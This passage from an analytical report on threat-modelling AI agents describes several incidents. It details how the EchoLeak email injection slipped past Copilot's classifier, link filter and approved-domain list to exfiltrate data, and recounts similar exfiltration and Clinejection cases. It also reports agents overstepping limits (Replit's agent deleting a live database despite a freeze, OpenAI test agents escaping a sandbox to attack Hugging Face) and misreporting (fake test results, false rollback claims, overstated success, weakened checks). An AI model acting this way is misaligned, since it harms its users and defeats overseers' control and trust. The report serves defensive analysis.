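| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
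| Hidden context exposure (in 2025, system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

Improper output handling (passing a model's output to other software without checking it) fell the most in the ranking, and unbounded consumption (heavy use that runs up costs or slows a service) rose the most. Hidden context exposure seems to be a broader version of the older entry on leaked system prompts, so their ranks are not strictly comparable.

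The changes could come from the vote, the incident data or both. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by another security vendor, says the community vote is still the main basis for the ranking. It also quotes OWASP as saying that the disagreements between the vote and the data "taught us more than the agreements did". Michael Bargury, whose company, Zenity, backs the project, says in OWASP's announcement that the vote and the data agree most clearly on excessive agency.

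Prompt injection kept first place, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that it accounts for relatively few of the recorded incidents. The voters may be overestimating the danger. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software suppliers to sophisticated attacks on AI models, because the older methods are cheaper and more reliable.

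The incident data could also be misleading. An injected agent uses genuine credentials, so a victim may notice that a file has leaked without discovering that an email caused the leak. Developers' precautions may have kept some injections out of the record. The classifiers set aside 1,075 records because they lacked detail, and those could include injections that nobody investigated properly.

Not all of OWASP's 7,714 incidents caused harm, also because a vulnerability database lists flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. In the Agent Incident Registry, only two of the 199 responsible disclosures involved realized harm. A ranking based on both vulnerability and incident databases therefore mixes evidence of flaws researchers can find with evidence of what has hurt people. Experts had good reason to keep their judgment about prompt injection despite the incident counts, but the counts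 do not confirm that judgment.

### What an incident report would have to record

The registry has fields for the safeguard in place and whether it was bypassed. For 390 of the 487 records, or 80 percent, the public sources do not mention how any control performed. It is therefore unclear whether the operator had no safeguard or had one that failed, so no one could choose between the grades "named but uncontrolled" and "controlled, but the control failed" for those records. Kumar and colleagues also could not establish how much tool access the agent had in any case. They add that people seldom report controls that hold.

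Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts from universities and industry about what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They list 17 elements, including the full message history, the model's reasoning, all the data the agent read or changed, the identity it used and the chain of people or agents who delegated the task. Three pairs of elements let a reader compare the system's design with what it did, which is necessary for checking a threat model.

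| As designed | As it happened | What the pair could show about the salary file |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy the agent could have | Autonomy it exercised | The agent sent a reply without the approval it was supposed to need |
| Tools available to it | Tools it called, with inputs and responses | The agent opened the file with a tool that answering mail did not require |
| Planned arrangement of agents | Agents that took part | A second agent passed on the stranger's instruction |

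Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan published an earlier framework for analyzing agent incidents in 2025. Like them, Pustozerova and colleagues ask which tools the agent used during the incident. They describe the earlier framework as focused on incidents other than security breaches, and add three groups of fields that help trace an attacker. The first covers what the agent read from and wrote to memory, which can reveal tampering. The second covers delegation and trust boundaries, which can reveal where a breach began. The third covers messages between agents, which can reveal harm that arises only from their interaction.

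The list of 17 elements has no separate entry for safeguards or for the operator's own threat model. An investigator could use the list to reconstruct the whole incident and still not know whether the operator had considered it beforehand. To show that, a report would also need to include the relevant passage of the threat model with its date, or state that no such passage existed.

US agencies have started with agents that nobody attacked. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed"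 means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so an action caused by prompt injection doesn't count as the primary cause of a control incident.

The agencies and the threat lists define "rogue" agents differently. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) uses the term for agents that fit the agencies' definition. Kumar and colleagues, applying OWASP's category of the same name, also include agents that an adversary operates, so incident counts from the two sources would measure different things.

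In practice, an investigator may also need to know the cause of an incident before choosing how to report it. A leak of the salary file is a security incident if a stranger's email caused it and a control incident if the agent acted unprompted. It may be neither if the employee mistyped the address, since the agent did what she told it. Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge that the threat model determines whether an agent faithfully carrying out a dangerous instruction from an authorized user counts as a security incident. A common form for all these cases would let investigators report an incident before settling its cause.

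NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of workshop slides, likewise describes plans for separate work on attacks against AI and on misuse and malfunction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on that workshop, which more than 400 people attended in May. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. The announcement still lists evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for future work.

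The key practices would nevertheless help with two of the gaps in the registry. They cover near-misses, which could reveal some of the occasions when a control worked. They also include writing a control policy with planned responses to defined scenarios. If an organization later published that policy, outsiders could check whether its scenarios included a given incident. Under one practice, security staff should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently, which is itself a threat assumption.

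### Reporting duties

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. It has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for such systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models report separately to the EU's AI Office, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how.

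Article 73 requires a report only when harm occurs. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that flaws such as EchoLeak fall outside it unless they lead to the kinds of harm the Act defines. Reports under the article should therefore include few of the disclosures and demonstrations that make up 285 of the registry's 487 records. These reports would be a better source than the registry on actual harm, but a poor source on attacks that controls had stopped.

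The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but it does not specify fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may pass before anyone notices an attack planted gradually.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products. According to *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026), this duty is not aimed at excessive agency. If an agent deletes a database using permissions that its operator deliberately gave it, there may be no vulnerability to report.

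People harmed by an agent need information too. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that NIST's playbook leaves them unprotected. The key practices tell organizations to set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders and to coordinate with affected parties, but they are voluntary.

Fuller incident reports would also create risks. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could provoke an incident to get confidential information into the report, or design an attack that the reporting scheme would not capture. A compromised agent might also alter its logs. They therefore recommend tamper-resistant records, with more detail for a court than for the public. They also cite European aviation, where some reports are compulsory, investigators remove identifying details, and the rules protect people who file reports from punishment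 for honest mistakes.

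## An injected agent: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a company's files by sending one of its employees an email. The flaw, which they named EchoLeak, was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. The attack closely resembles the injected message in the email agent example. It is a good test of foresight because researchers had been describing this kind of attack for two years.

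### What was in writing by January 2025

Prompt injection is indirect when the instruction comes from material the model retrieves rather than from the user. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) credit Greshake and colleagues with showing in 2023 that hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot override its rules. Liu and colleagues warned the same year that applications built on language models could leak data or run an attacker's code.

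Prompt injection was also first on OWASP's 2023 list of risks for language-model applications. Reddy and Gujral matched every step of EchoLeak to a heading in that list, but only afterwards, and the headings are broad enough to fit many attacks. The 2025 edition, released in late 2024, came much closer to EchoLeak, with an entry on excessive agency that describes a hijacked mail assistant. The lists written specifically for agents appeared too late to count as anticipating the flaw.

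Researchers had also shown such thefts in real products. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists 13 cases from April 2023 to December 2024 in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The affected products include ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and, in August 2024, Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which the data left.

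### How an email could send out files

Before Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats and adds relevant material to the prompt. Only the organization's employees can type instructions into Copilot, but anyone who can email an employee can put text where Copilot may find it.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim's own account. The researchers wrote a long email that covered many ordinary workplace subjects, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. They included instructions for Copilot to take the most sensitive information available and add it to a web address that the attacker controlled. When the employee who received the email asked about one of those subjects, Copilot's answer included an image at that address. The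 employee's browser automatically requested the image, and the request carried the information to the attacker.

Aim called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to click on anything, though Kumar and colleagues point out that she still had to ask Copilot a question.

Microsoft had several defenses along this path, and each relied on an assumption that turned out to be wrong.

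| Defense | Assumption | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions in incoming text | Such instructions look as if someone wrote them for an AI | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers | The filter recognizes every way of writing a link | It missed an alternative notation, which also works for images |
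| A list of approved sites from which the browser may load images | Approved sites do not pass requests on to other sites | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any outside address |
| References to the sources of an answer | The employee can see which email influenced the answer | The email asked the reader not to refer to it, and Copilot complied |

Once the email had passed the classifier, nothing separated it from the company's internal files. Reddy and Gujral consider this a failure of least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the access it needs.

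Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published its findings in June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Ravia reports that Microsoft also confirmed no customers were affected. The Agent Incident Registry therefore counts EchoLeak as a demonstration. Customers could hardly have checked Microsoft's account themselves, because a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

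### The category, the chain or the filter

Microsoft's internal threat model for Copilot is not public, so we can only infer from the product what its engineers expected. They had built a classifier for this type of attack and restricted links and images in Copilot's answers, so they had evidently considered how an injected instruction might get in and how data might get out. The grade is "controlled, but the control failed".

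OWASP's 2025 entry gets the same grade. One of its remedies was to give the assistant a mail tool that cannot send messages, but Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot already could not send email on its own. The data leaked through an image in Copilot's answer to the employee. A read-only version of our email agent could leak the salary file the same way if the program that displays its answers loads images from the web.

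Microsoft had therefore anticipated the category of attack, but probably not this particular chain of permitted features. To predict it, an analyst would have had to check the services on more than two dozen approved domains for one that fetches outside addresses, and connect that service to a gap in the link filter. Aim's researchers first found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but it required the victim to accept an invitation. They kept looking until they found a route through Teams that did not. They reported several chains to Microsoft, so covering one of them in a threat model would still have left others open.

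Relying on the classifier to stop malicious emails was a more avoidable mistake. Ravia explains that the instructions in Aim's email are inherently hard to detect because they could easily pass for a request to a colleague. He adds that good examples for training a classifier are scarce. An attacker can also keep rewording an email until one version gets through. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, a rate he considers "very much a failing grade" in web security.

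The link filter and the list of approved sites were fixed rules, the kind of safeguard that David C recommends over detecting malicious text. They failed too, because neither covered every way for data to leave. Fixed rules are more predictable than a classifier, but someone still has to find the routes they miss.

Ravia argues that EchoLeak belongs to a new class of attack, the "LLM scope violation", in which an outsider's text directs the model to data the outsider has no right to see. He compares it to the stack overflow, a type of buffer overflow (writing past the end of a program's memory area) whose name helped engineers develop a specific defense. Willison (2025), commenting on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, instead saw an extended version of attacks already known from a dozen products. The earlier cases support Willison, and Aim had a commercial interest in calling the attack new because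 it was developing protection against scope violations. Still, the new term is useful because it focuses attention on what data a message can reach rather than how the message is worded.

### The lethal trifecta

Five days after Aim published its findings, Willison wrote that an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An analyst can look for these properties in a system diagram without listing attacks or guessing what an attacker might write. Our email agent has all three, since it can open the salary file, read strangers' messages and send replies.

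Willison recommends removing one of the properties. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) applies similar reasoning to more complicated attacks, in which a hidden instruction stays inactive in many agents until a later message activates it. The paper maps the conditions that must occur together and looks for the smallest sets of controls that block every path, since filtering prompts is not enough on its own.

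The trifecta covers only data theft, and an agent that cannot communicate with outsiders could still follow an injected instruction to delete files. An agent's means of sending data out can also be hard to recognize, because Willison includes anything that makes a web request, such as loading an image or showing a link that the user might click. An analyst who trusted Copilot's list of approved sites could have concluded that the assistant had no way to send data out.

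Other companies made similar mistakes after EchoLeak. Willison has collected these demonstrations:

- In September 2025, researchers found that a list of approved image sites for Salesforce's agents still included an expired domain. They registered the domain and received customer data there.
- In November 2025, researchers found that Antigravity, Google's coding tool, could visit an approved site where anyone can set up a page that records incoming requests.
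- In January 2026, researchers used Anthropic's own file-upload service to get files out of Claude Cowork, its general-purpose agent. The service was on the approved list, and the injected instructions supplied the attacker's account key.
- In May 2026, researchers found that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user without approval. Images in those emails could carry data out when the user opened them.

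In each of the first three cases, the company took the threat seriously enough to restrict where its agent could send requests, but it still approved a destination that an attacker could use.

### An unauthorized release of Cline

An incident in February 2026 did cause harm, and it probably began with a prompt injection. In December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, had added an agent to sort the problem reports on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report. The report's title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands. In *Clinejection* (2026), security researcher Adnan Khan explains how an attacker could use a title to make the agent run malicious code.

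The agent did not have the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline, which, as Willison notes, limited what an injection could do directly. But it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the automated job that published nightly test versions. Code planted in the cache could run in that job and steal its credentials, which also worked for regular releases. The shared cache therefore broke the separation between the agent's job and the publishing job, much as Microsoft's shared list of signing keys had helped break the separation between its consumer and enterprise accounts.

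Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and tried three more times to reach the developers. They did not fix it until 9 February, the day he made it public. They also tried to cancel the publishing credentials but deleted the wrong one. GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) records that on 17 February someone used the credential that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool with an altered installation script. For about eight hours, developers who installed the update also got OpenClaw, another AI agent, without asking for it. The harm was limited because OpenClaw is a widely used open-source assistant and the Cline program itself was unchanged.

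It is not certain that the intruder obtained the credential through prompt injection. Khan says the intruder "presumably" exploited the same flaw, although he found signs of cache tampering from around the beginning of February. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists test reports that an attacker opened and closed in late January, which also suggests that the intruder got in through the agent. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states without qualification that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan published.

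Khan does not mention a threat model by Cline's developers, so we cannot assess one. He says the security company Aikido had publicly described the same misconfiguration. More importantly, the developers had his private report of this exact weakness for 39 days before they acted, so having someone read the security inbox would have helped them more than a longer list of threats.

In a much larger theft that also involved an AI tool, thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they used an internal AI tool together with an engineer's computer, which they had already infected through a fake job interview. They were therefore outside attackers in the terms used here, and there is no indication that they used prompt injection. Injection may become more common in crime,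 since *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for it.

### Useful agents need all three properties

The main objection to Willison's remedy is that removing a property often makes an agent less useful. An assistant that handles mail has to read messages from strangers, look things up and write back. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft's patches reportedly let customers keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts, but that Copilot then misses relevant information. It might be unable to tell an employee what a supplier had written, for example.

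OpenAI made a similar trade with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting introduced in June 2026. It limits outgoing web requests, which leaves an injected instruction fewer ways to send data out, though the instruction can still distort an answer. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the setting was "not meant for everyone" because it makes ChatGPT less useful, and recommended it to people at higher risk. Willison concludes that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

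Anthropic has tried to keep all three properties and block dangerous actions instead. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" that checks actions so that the user does not have to approve each one. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tried 72 injection scenarios in a test Anthropic commissioned, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Asking the user for approval is evidently a weak alternative. In another study, 1,053 paid developers were each asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent refused. Auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of those commands.

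These results suggest that developers can build much better defenses once they know what to test for. But even if real attacks resembled the test scenarios and the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent. Attackers will also look for methods that the test did not include, as Aim's researchers did with Microsoft's classifier. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could stop an attack in which a project's setup instructions tell the agent to run a secretly malicious helper program.

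The objection is also stronger for an agent's whole job than for any single task. Over a week, our email agent may need to read strangers' messages, open private files and send replies, but it does not need the salary file to answer a stranger's question about Thursday's meeting. Its designers could therefore apply the rule from Willison's exchange with Bista, and let the employee attach a file herself when a stranger has a good reason to ask for one. She would lose some convenience, but only on those occasions.

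## An agent with no attacker: the Replit database deletion, 2025

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user had told it to stop making changes. No outsider planted an instruction or stole a password, so a filter for injected text, such as Microsoft's, would not have prevented the deletion.

The agent belonged to Replit, whose website lets people build and run software by describing what they want, a practice known as "vibe coding". The user was Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs.

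### Nine days on one database

Lemkin was building an app around a directory of business contacts. He described his progress publicly from the start, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) mentions a blog post from 12 July.

Programmers normally test changes on a development database and keep customers' data in a separate production database. Replit used one database for both, so the agent could alter live data whenever it worked on the code. SaaStr says in its own account that it never imagined they were the same database.

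Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. He told the agent "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze and the warnings were all text in a chat, and SaaStr says Replit's design provided no way to enforce a freeze.

On 17 July, Lemkin complained that the agent had been hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The next day he announced that it had deleted the production database. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces his posts, in which the agent confirms that it ran the command "db:push" without asking. Commands with that name usually change a database's tables to match the program's code, which can destroy data. The deletion removed records on 1,206 executives and more than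 1,196 companies.

SaaStr says the agent "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. The agent wrote, "I deleted the entire database without permission", and called this a catastrophic error of judgment. Such confessions are weak evidence of why an agent acted, because a language model composes its explanation when someone asks for one, and an angry user's questions can shape the answer. The evidence for the deletion itself is stronger, since Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it on 20 July.

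The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back because it had destroyed every version of the database. But Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature and it worked. Fast Company, as quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, instead credits Replit with the recovery. The data was recovered, so the lasting harm was small, although SaaStr says the false claim nearly stopped it from recovering anything.

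Replit had offered database rollback for only two months. In May, Soto (2025) explained in *Replit App History* that each checkpoint now saved an app's data along with its code. Soto was writing for Neon, which supplied Replit's databases. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide also told users that a rollback would undo database changes. Masad said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation, so it may not have had this information.

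### Replit's changes

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He promised to separate development and production databases automatically, fix the agent so that it searches Replit's documentation, and add a chat-only mode for planning without changing the code. He also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, NDTV reports.

The first change, separate databases for new apps, was available in a test version by 21 July, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), which condenses posts from Replit's blog.

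According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can read live data only through a copy. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies any changes to the structure of the tables, but flags those that could remove data and waits for approval first.

A user can still lose data this way by approving a change without reading it. If someone renames a column and does not confirm the rename when asked, Replit drops the column's data. Some older apps also went on sharing databases for almost another year, because under the previous system anyone who copied an app also got a connection to the original app's database. Replit shut these shared databases down on 8 June 2026.

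### Four explanations for one deletion

None of the usual adversaries fits this event perfectly. It has at least four possible explanations, and engineers would choose different controls depending on which one they accepted.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Control it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Careless user | Lemkin kept working on live data with an agent he knew ignored freezes | Training, clearer warnings, a separate copy of the data |
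| Careless operator | Replit let the agent write to live data and gave users no enforceable freeze | Separate databases and narrower permissions |
| Misaligned agent | The agent acted against explicit orders and produced fake data | Independent monitoring, further training of the model |
| Plain error | The agent misread empty query results and attempted a repair | A preview of what a command will delete, better documentation |

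Part of the case against Lemkin comes from the post in which he announced the deletion, where he said he had been eager to return to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". An experienced engineer would have stopped or made a separate backup. But Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and sold its service to people who were not engineers. SaaStr asks "Our fault?" about the shared database, and it is hard to blame a customer for not checking for a problem he had no reason to suspect.

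Whether the agent was misaligned depends on the definition. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" so broadly that ignoring a freeze would probably count as misalignment. SaaStr also accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, but the agent's false claim about rollback is weak evidence of this because it made the damage look worse than it was. The fake data and reports are better evidence of deception, although a model that had learned to produce output that looks successful might write them without any plan to deceive.

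The evidence is strongest against the operator, Replit. Masad said the deletion should never have been possible, which amounts to admitting that the product was at fault, whatever the agent was doing. Separate databases would have saved the data under any of the four explanations, but they would not have helped with the fake test results. Lemkin could have caught those only by running the tests himself or having someone else run them.

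### What the documents of early 2025 contained

Replit's threat model is not public, but its announcements suggest what risks the company had considered. According to Plushcap's summary of one post, Replit said it was restricting the agent at the operating-system level to prevent accidental erasure of important files. In the same post, Replit announced separate development and production databases. Plushcap's list of Replit's posts appears to date the post to 15 May 2025, two months before the deletion.

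If the summary is accurate, Replit had considered that its agent might accidentally erase data and had already chosen the remedy that would have protected Lemkin, separate databases. His app did not yet have them. Replit's *May 16, 2025* (2025), the release notes for a week "all about safety and security", lists security scans and the new project history but not separate databases. It also lists a feature that lets the agent set up a database and handle the details. On this evidence the grade is "named but uncontrolled", though the internal document could change it.

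In an article for Neon, Soto warned that "a bad migration, a dropped table" could do damage that is hard to undo when an agent works with real data. (A migration is a change to a database's structure.) This matches what happened fairly closely. Soto offered rollback as the answer, and it did work once Lemkin tried it. But rollback depends on the user knowing it exists, and the agent had told Lemkin that it didn't.

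OWASP's 2025 entry on excessive agency also fits closely, and it applies whatever caused the model to malfunction. Replit's agent had more permissions than it needed during a freeze, and it could take a destructive action without anyone's approval. OWASP recommended limiting both. The nearest grade is "controlled, but the control failed", although nobody had applied the recommended controls. Microsoft's April 2025 taxonomy gets "broad category only" for its heading on misinterpreted instructions. The agent's later messages restate the freeze instruction correctly, so misinterpretation may not have been the problem.

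### Why a search for attackers misses it

As with the mistyped address in the email example, STRIDE would probably not have helped an analyst anticipate the deletion, because the agent's database login authorized it to change everything. Only Lemkin's chat messages forbade the deletion, and a diagram of access rights does not include them.

The weakness that makes prompt injection possible also affects a legitimate user's prohibition, which is only more text in the prompt that the model might not follow. The freeze was a prohibition of this kind, so it could not serve as a security control.

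Methods that rate an adversary's capability and intent have a further problem here because the incident had no adversary. An analyst using them might therefore give the threat a low score or leave it out.

### The deletion worked through STPA

Safety engineers have long dealt with harm that nobody intended. One of their methods is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or program takes an action that is unsafe in the circumstances or fails to take one that is needed. The analyst tries to identify these failures before they happen, and can include an adversary as a possible cause but does not need to assume one.

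She begins with the losses the people involved want to avoid. For Lemkin's app, these could be the permanent loss of customer data, a live app that stops working, and decisions based on false information. She then identifies hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. One hazard is that live data changes without the owner's approval. Another is that the owner cannot restore the data, or believes he can't.

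Her next task is to draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what information comes back.

| Controller | What it controls | How it acts | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent and its tools | Permissions, documentation, software updates | Logs and customers' complaints |
| Lemkin | The agent and the app | Instructions, approvals, rollbacks | The agent's messages, the app, the database viewer |
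| Agent | The code and the database | Commands | Query results and error messages |

The table shows two weaknesses. The development and live versions of the app share a database, so any command meant for one also affects the other. Lemkin also learns much of what he knows about the agent's work from the agent itself.

The analyst then takes each control action and asks when it would be unsafe. STPA has four standard questions for this.

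| Question | An unsafe control action in this system |
|---|---|
| Could it be unsafe not to act? | Lemkin does not start a rollback after live data has disappeared |
| Could it be unsafe to act? | The agent changes the tables while they hold live data and a freeze is in force |
| Could the action come too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The agent changes the tables before finding out why its queries return nothing |
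| Could it stop too soon or last too long? | The agent goes on editing code after the freeze has begun |

Finally, she looks for causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. In the second row, the agent might treat an empty query result as proof that there is no data to lose, or assume that it is working on a test copy. It might also have the freeze in its prompt and run the command anyway, since no program blocks it. Each scenario leads to a requirement: check that the tables are really empty, separate the two databases, and have the platform refuse destructive commands during a freeze.

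The first row points to a safeguard that a list of attacks would be unlikely to produce. Lemkin might not start a rollback because he has never heard of it, or because the agent tells him it won't work. Replit should therefore show him the recovery options directly, so that he doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of them.

This worked example has the benefit of hindsight. An analyst in June 2025 would probably have found the unsafe change to live data, because STPA covers every action the agent can take and this was an obvious one. It is less certain that she would have anticipated the false claim about rollback, because she would have had to consider what happens when the agent's messages are wrong and then think of recovery as a case where that matters. She would have had no reason to predict that empty queries would trigger the deletion, but she would not have needed to, since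 separate databases protect live data from an agent's mistakes whatever their cause.

### What the method costs

STPA takes a lot of work. Suppose an agent has 15 kinds of command, and the user and the platform have five kinds of action each. Asking the four questions about each kind gives the analyst 100 combinations to consider. Many actions are also safe only in some situations, and each unsafe action may have several causal scenarios. A coding agent that can run any terminal command has no fixed list of actions, so the analyst has to group them and may group them badly.

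STPA also requires analysts to work out why a controller might choose the wrong action. An engineer can usually find the reasons in a thermostat's design, but for a language model she can only list plausible ones. STPA does not estimate probabilities, so a team with a small budget still has to decide which scenarios deserve attention. Analysts also need detailed knowledge of how the system works, which Lemkin did not have.

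Researchers have nonetheless begun to use STPA on AI. In 2025, Simon Mylius applied it to a published safety case for controlling an AI agent, and argued that it could reveal causes that a less structured analysis would miss. The student experiments described earlier tested STRIDE, so we can't use their recall figures to estimate how many hazards an STPA team would overlook.

Thinking about agents as controllers also draws attention to a danger that grows as companies hand over more of their operations. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) considers a proposal to let agents respond first when a company's systems fail. He expects them to fix many problems, but he worries about complicated failures in which an agent's attempted repair makes things worse. The engineers who step in would then have to understand the original fault and the agent's changes together,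 and they might have to fight an agent that keeps attempting repairs. This is a forecast, but the Replit deletion looks like a small version of it if the agent really was reacting to empty queries.

### Backups within the agent's reach

Lemkin recovered his data because the agent had not destroyed the stored versions. In April 2026, a customer of Railway, a company that hosts software, reported on X that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted both his company's production database and all the backups stored with it. The deletion took a single request to Railway and nine seconds. The agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had broken.

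The customer blamed failures at two vendors. His account is one side of a dispute, and the agent's confession deserves the same caution as the one Lemkin received. Still, the incident shows why a threat model should treat backups as part of the system. An analyst who listed "we can restore from backup" as the control for accidental deletion would then have to ask whether the same request could delete both the data and its backup. The STPA hazard about data that the owner cannot restore raises that question directly.

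### How often agents fail without an attacker

These two stories became known because customers were upset enough to publish them. The Agent Incident Registry lists 92 failures with no attacker, but it can't be used to calculate how often such failures occur. Three other counts give some idea of the scale, though each measures something different.

The closest thing to a rate for such failures comes from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, which examined 8,600 coding sessions from a public collection and its own staff's work in 2026. It found serious cases of an agent overstating its success in about 2 percent of sessions. In a similar share, which may overlap with the first, an agent seriously weakened or avoided a check on its work, for example by merging code without permission. Language models judged the sessions, and researchers checked samples to refine the models' instructions. A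 case could count as serious because the agent's conduct was blatant, even if it harmed nobody, so these figures don't measure how often agents cause damage. Almost half of the serious cases involving checks came from one user's sessions.

Transluce's first category, overselling, covers only cases where an agent makes the situation sound better than it is. It would include fake test results like those Lemkin complained about, but not the false claim that rollback was impossible, which made the situation sound worse.

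In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, looked for incidents that users had reported on X. They chose X partly because the Replit story had first appeared there. They collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 and used language models to filter and score them. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents of "scheming-related" behavior. That term covers agents that secretly pursue goals their users do not share, but also agents that merely act against instructions openly.

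Most of these cases are weak. The model scored each from 0 to 9, and 516 of the 698 (74 percent) received a 5, the lowest score that counted. Only one received an 8. In that case, a volunteer at a software project rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post shaming the volunteer. The model agreed well with two human reviewers on a test set of 52 posts, but neither people nor models can always detect a doctored screenshot or a user's exaggeration.

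Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so growing public interest does not easily explain the whole rise. Greater use of agents might explain it, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues had no count of how many agents were running.

The third count comes from Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which advertises 188 cases in which AI agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products for securing data and monitoring AI, so it benefits if such cases seem common. The 188 cases cannot simply be added to the other totals, because a well-known failure like Lemkin's could appear in several collections.

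## OpenAI's evaluation sandbox and the attack on Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider told them to, just as nobody had told Replit's agent to delete a database. Replit's agent misused access it already had, whereas OpenAI's agents found previously unknown security flaws and other people's credentials and used them to attack a company outside the test. Many of them acknowledged in their written reasoning that this went beyond their task, so they fit the definition of a misaligned agent much better than Replit's agent did.

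### What OpenAI had prepared for

OpenAI has not published a full threat model for the environment in which it tested these agents. The closest substitute is a passage in its technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, six weeks after the attack. In it, OpenAI lists the risks its controls addressed: unauthorized outbound network traffic, connections to prohibited destinations, and too little information about what each model was doing on the network. OpenAI says the controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". A company that describes its old assumptions after an attack may remember them selectively, so any grades based on this passage are provisional.

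Each agent worked in a container, a closed-off portion of a computer with its own files and tools. Many tasks required extra software, and OpenAI did not want its agents downloading it directly from the internet. OpenAI therefore ran its own installation of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. Agents requested packages from Artifactory, which fetched them from the internet if it had no copy.

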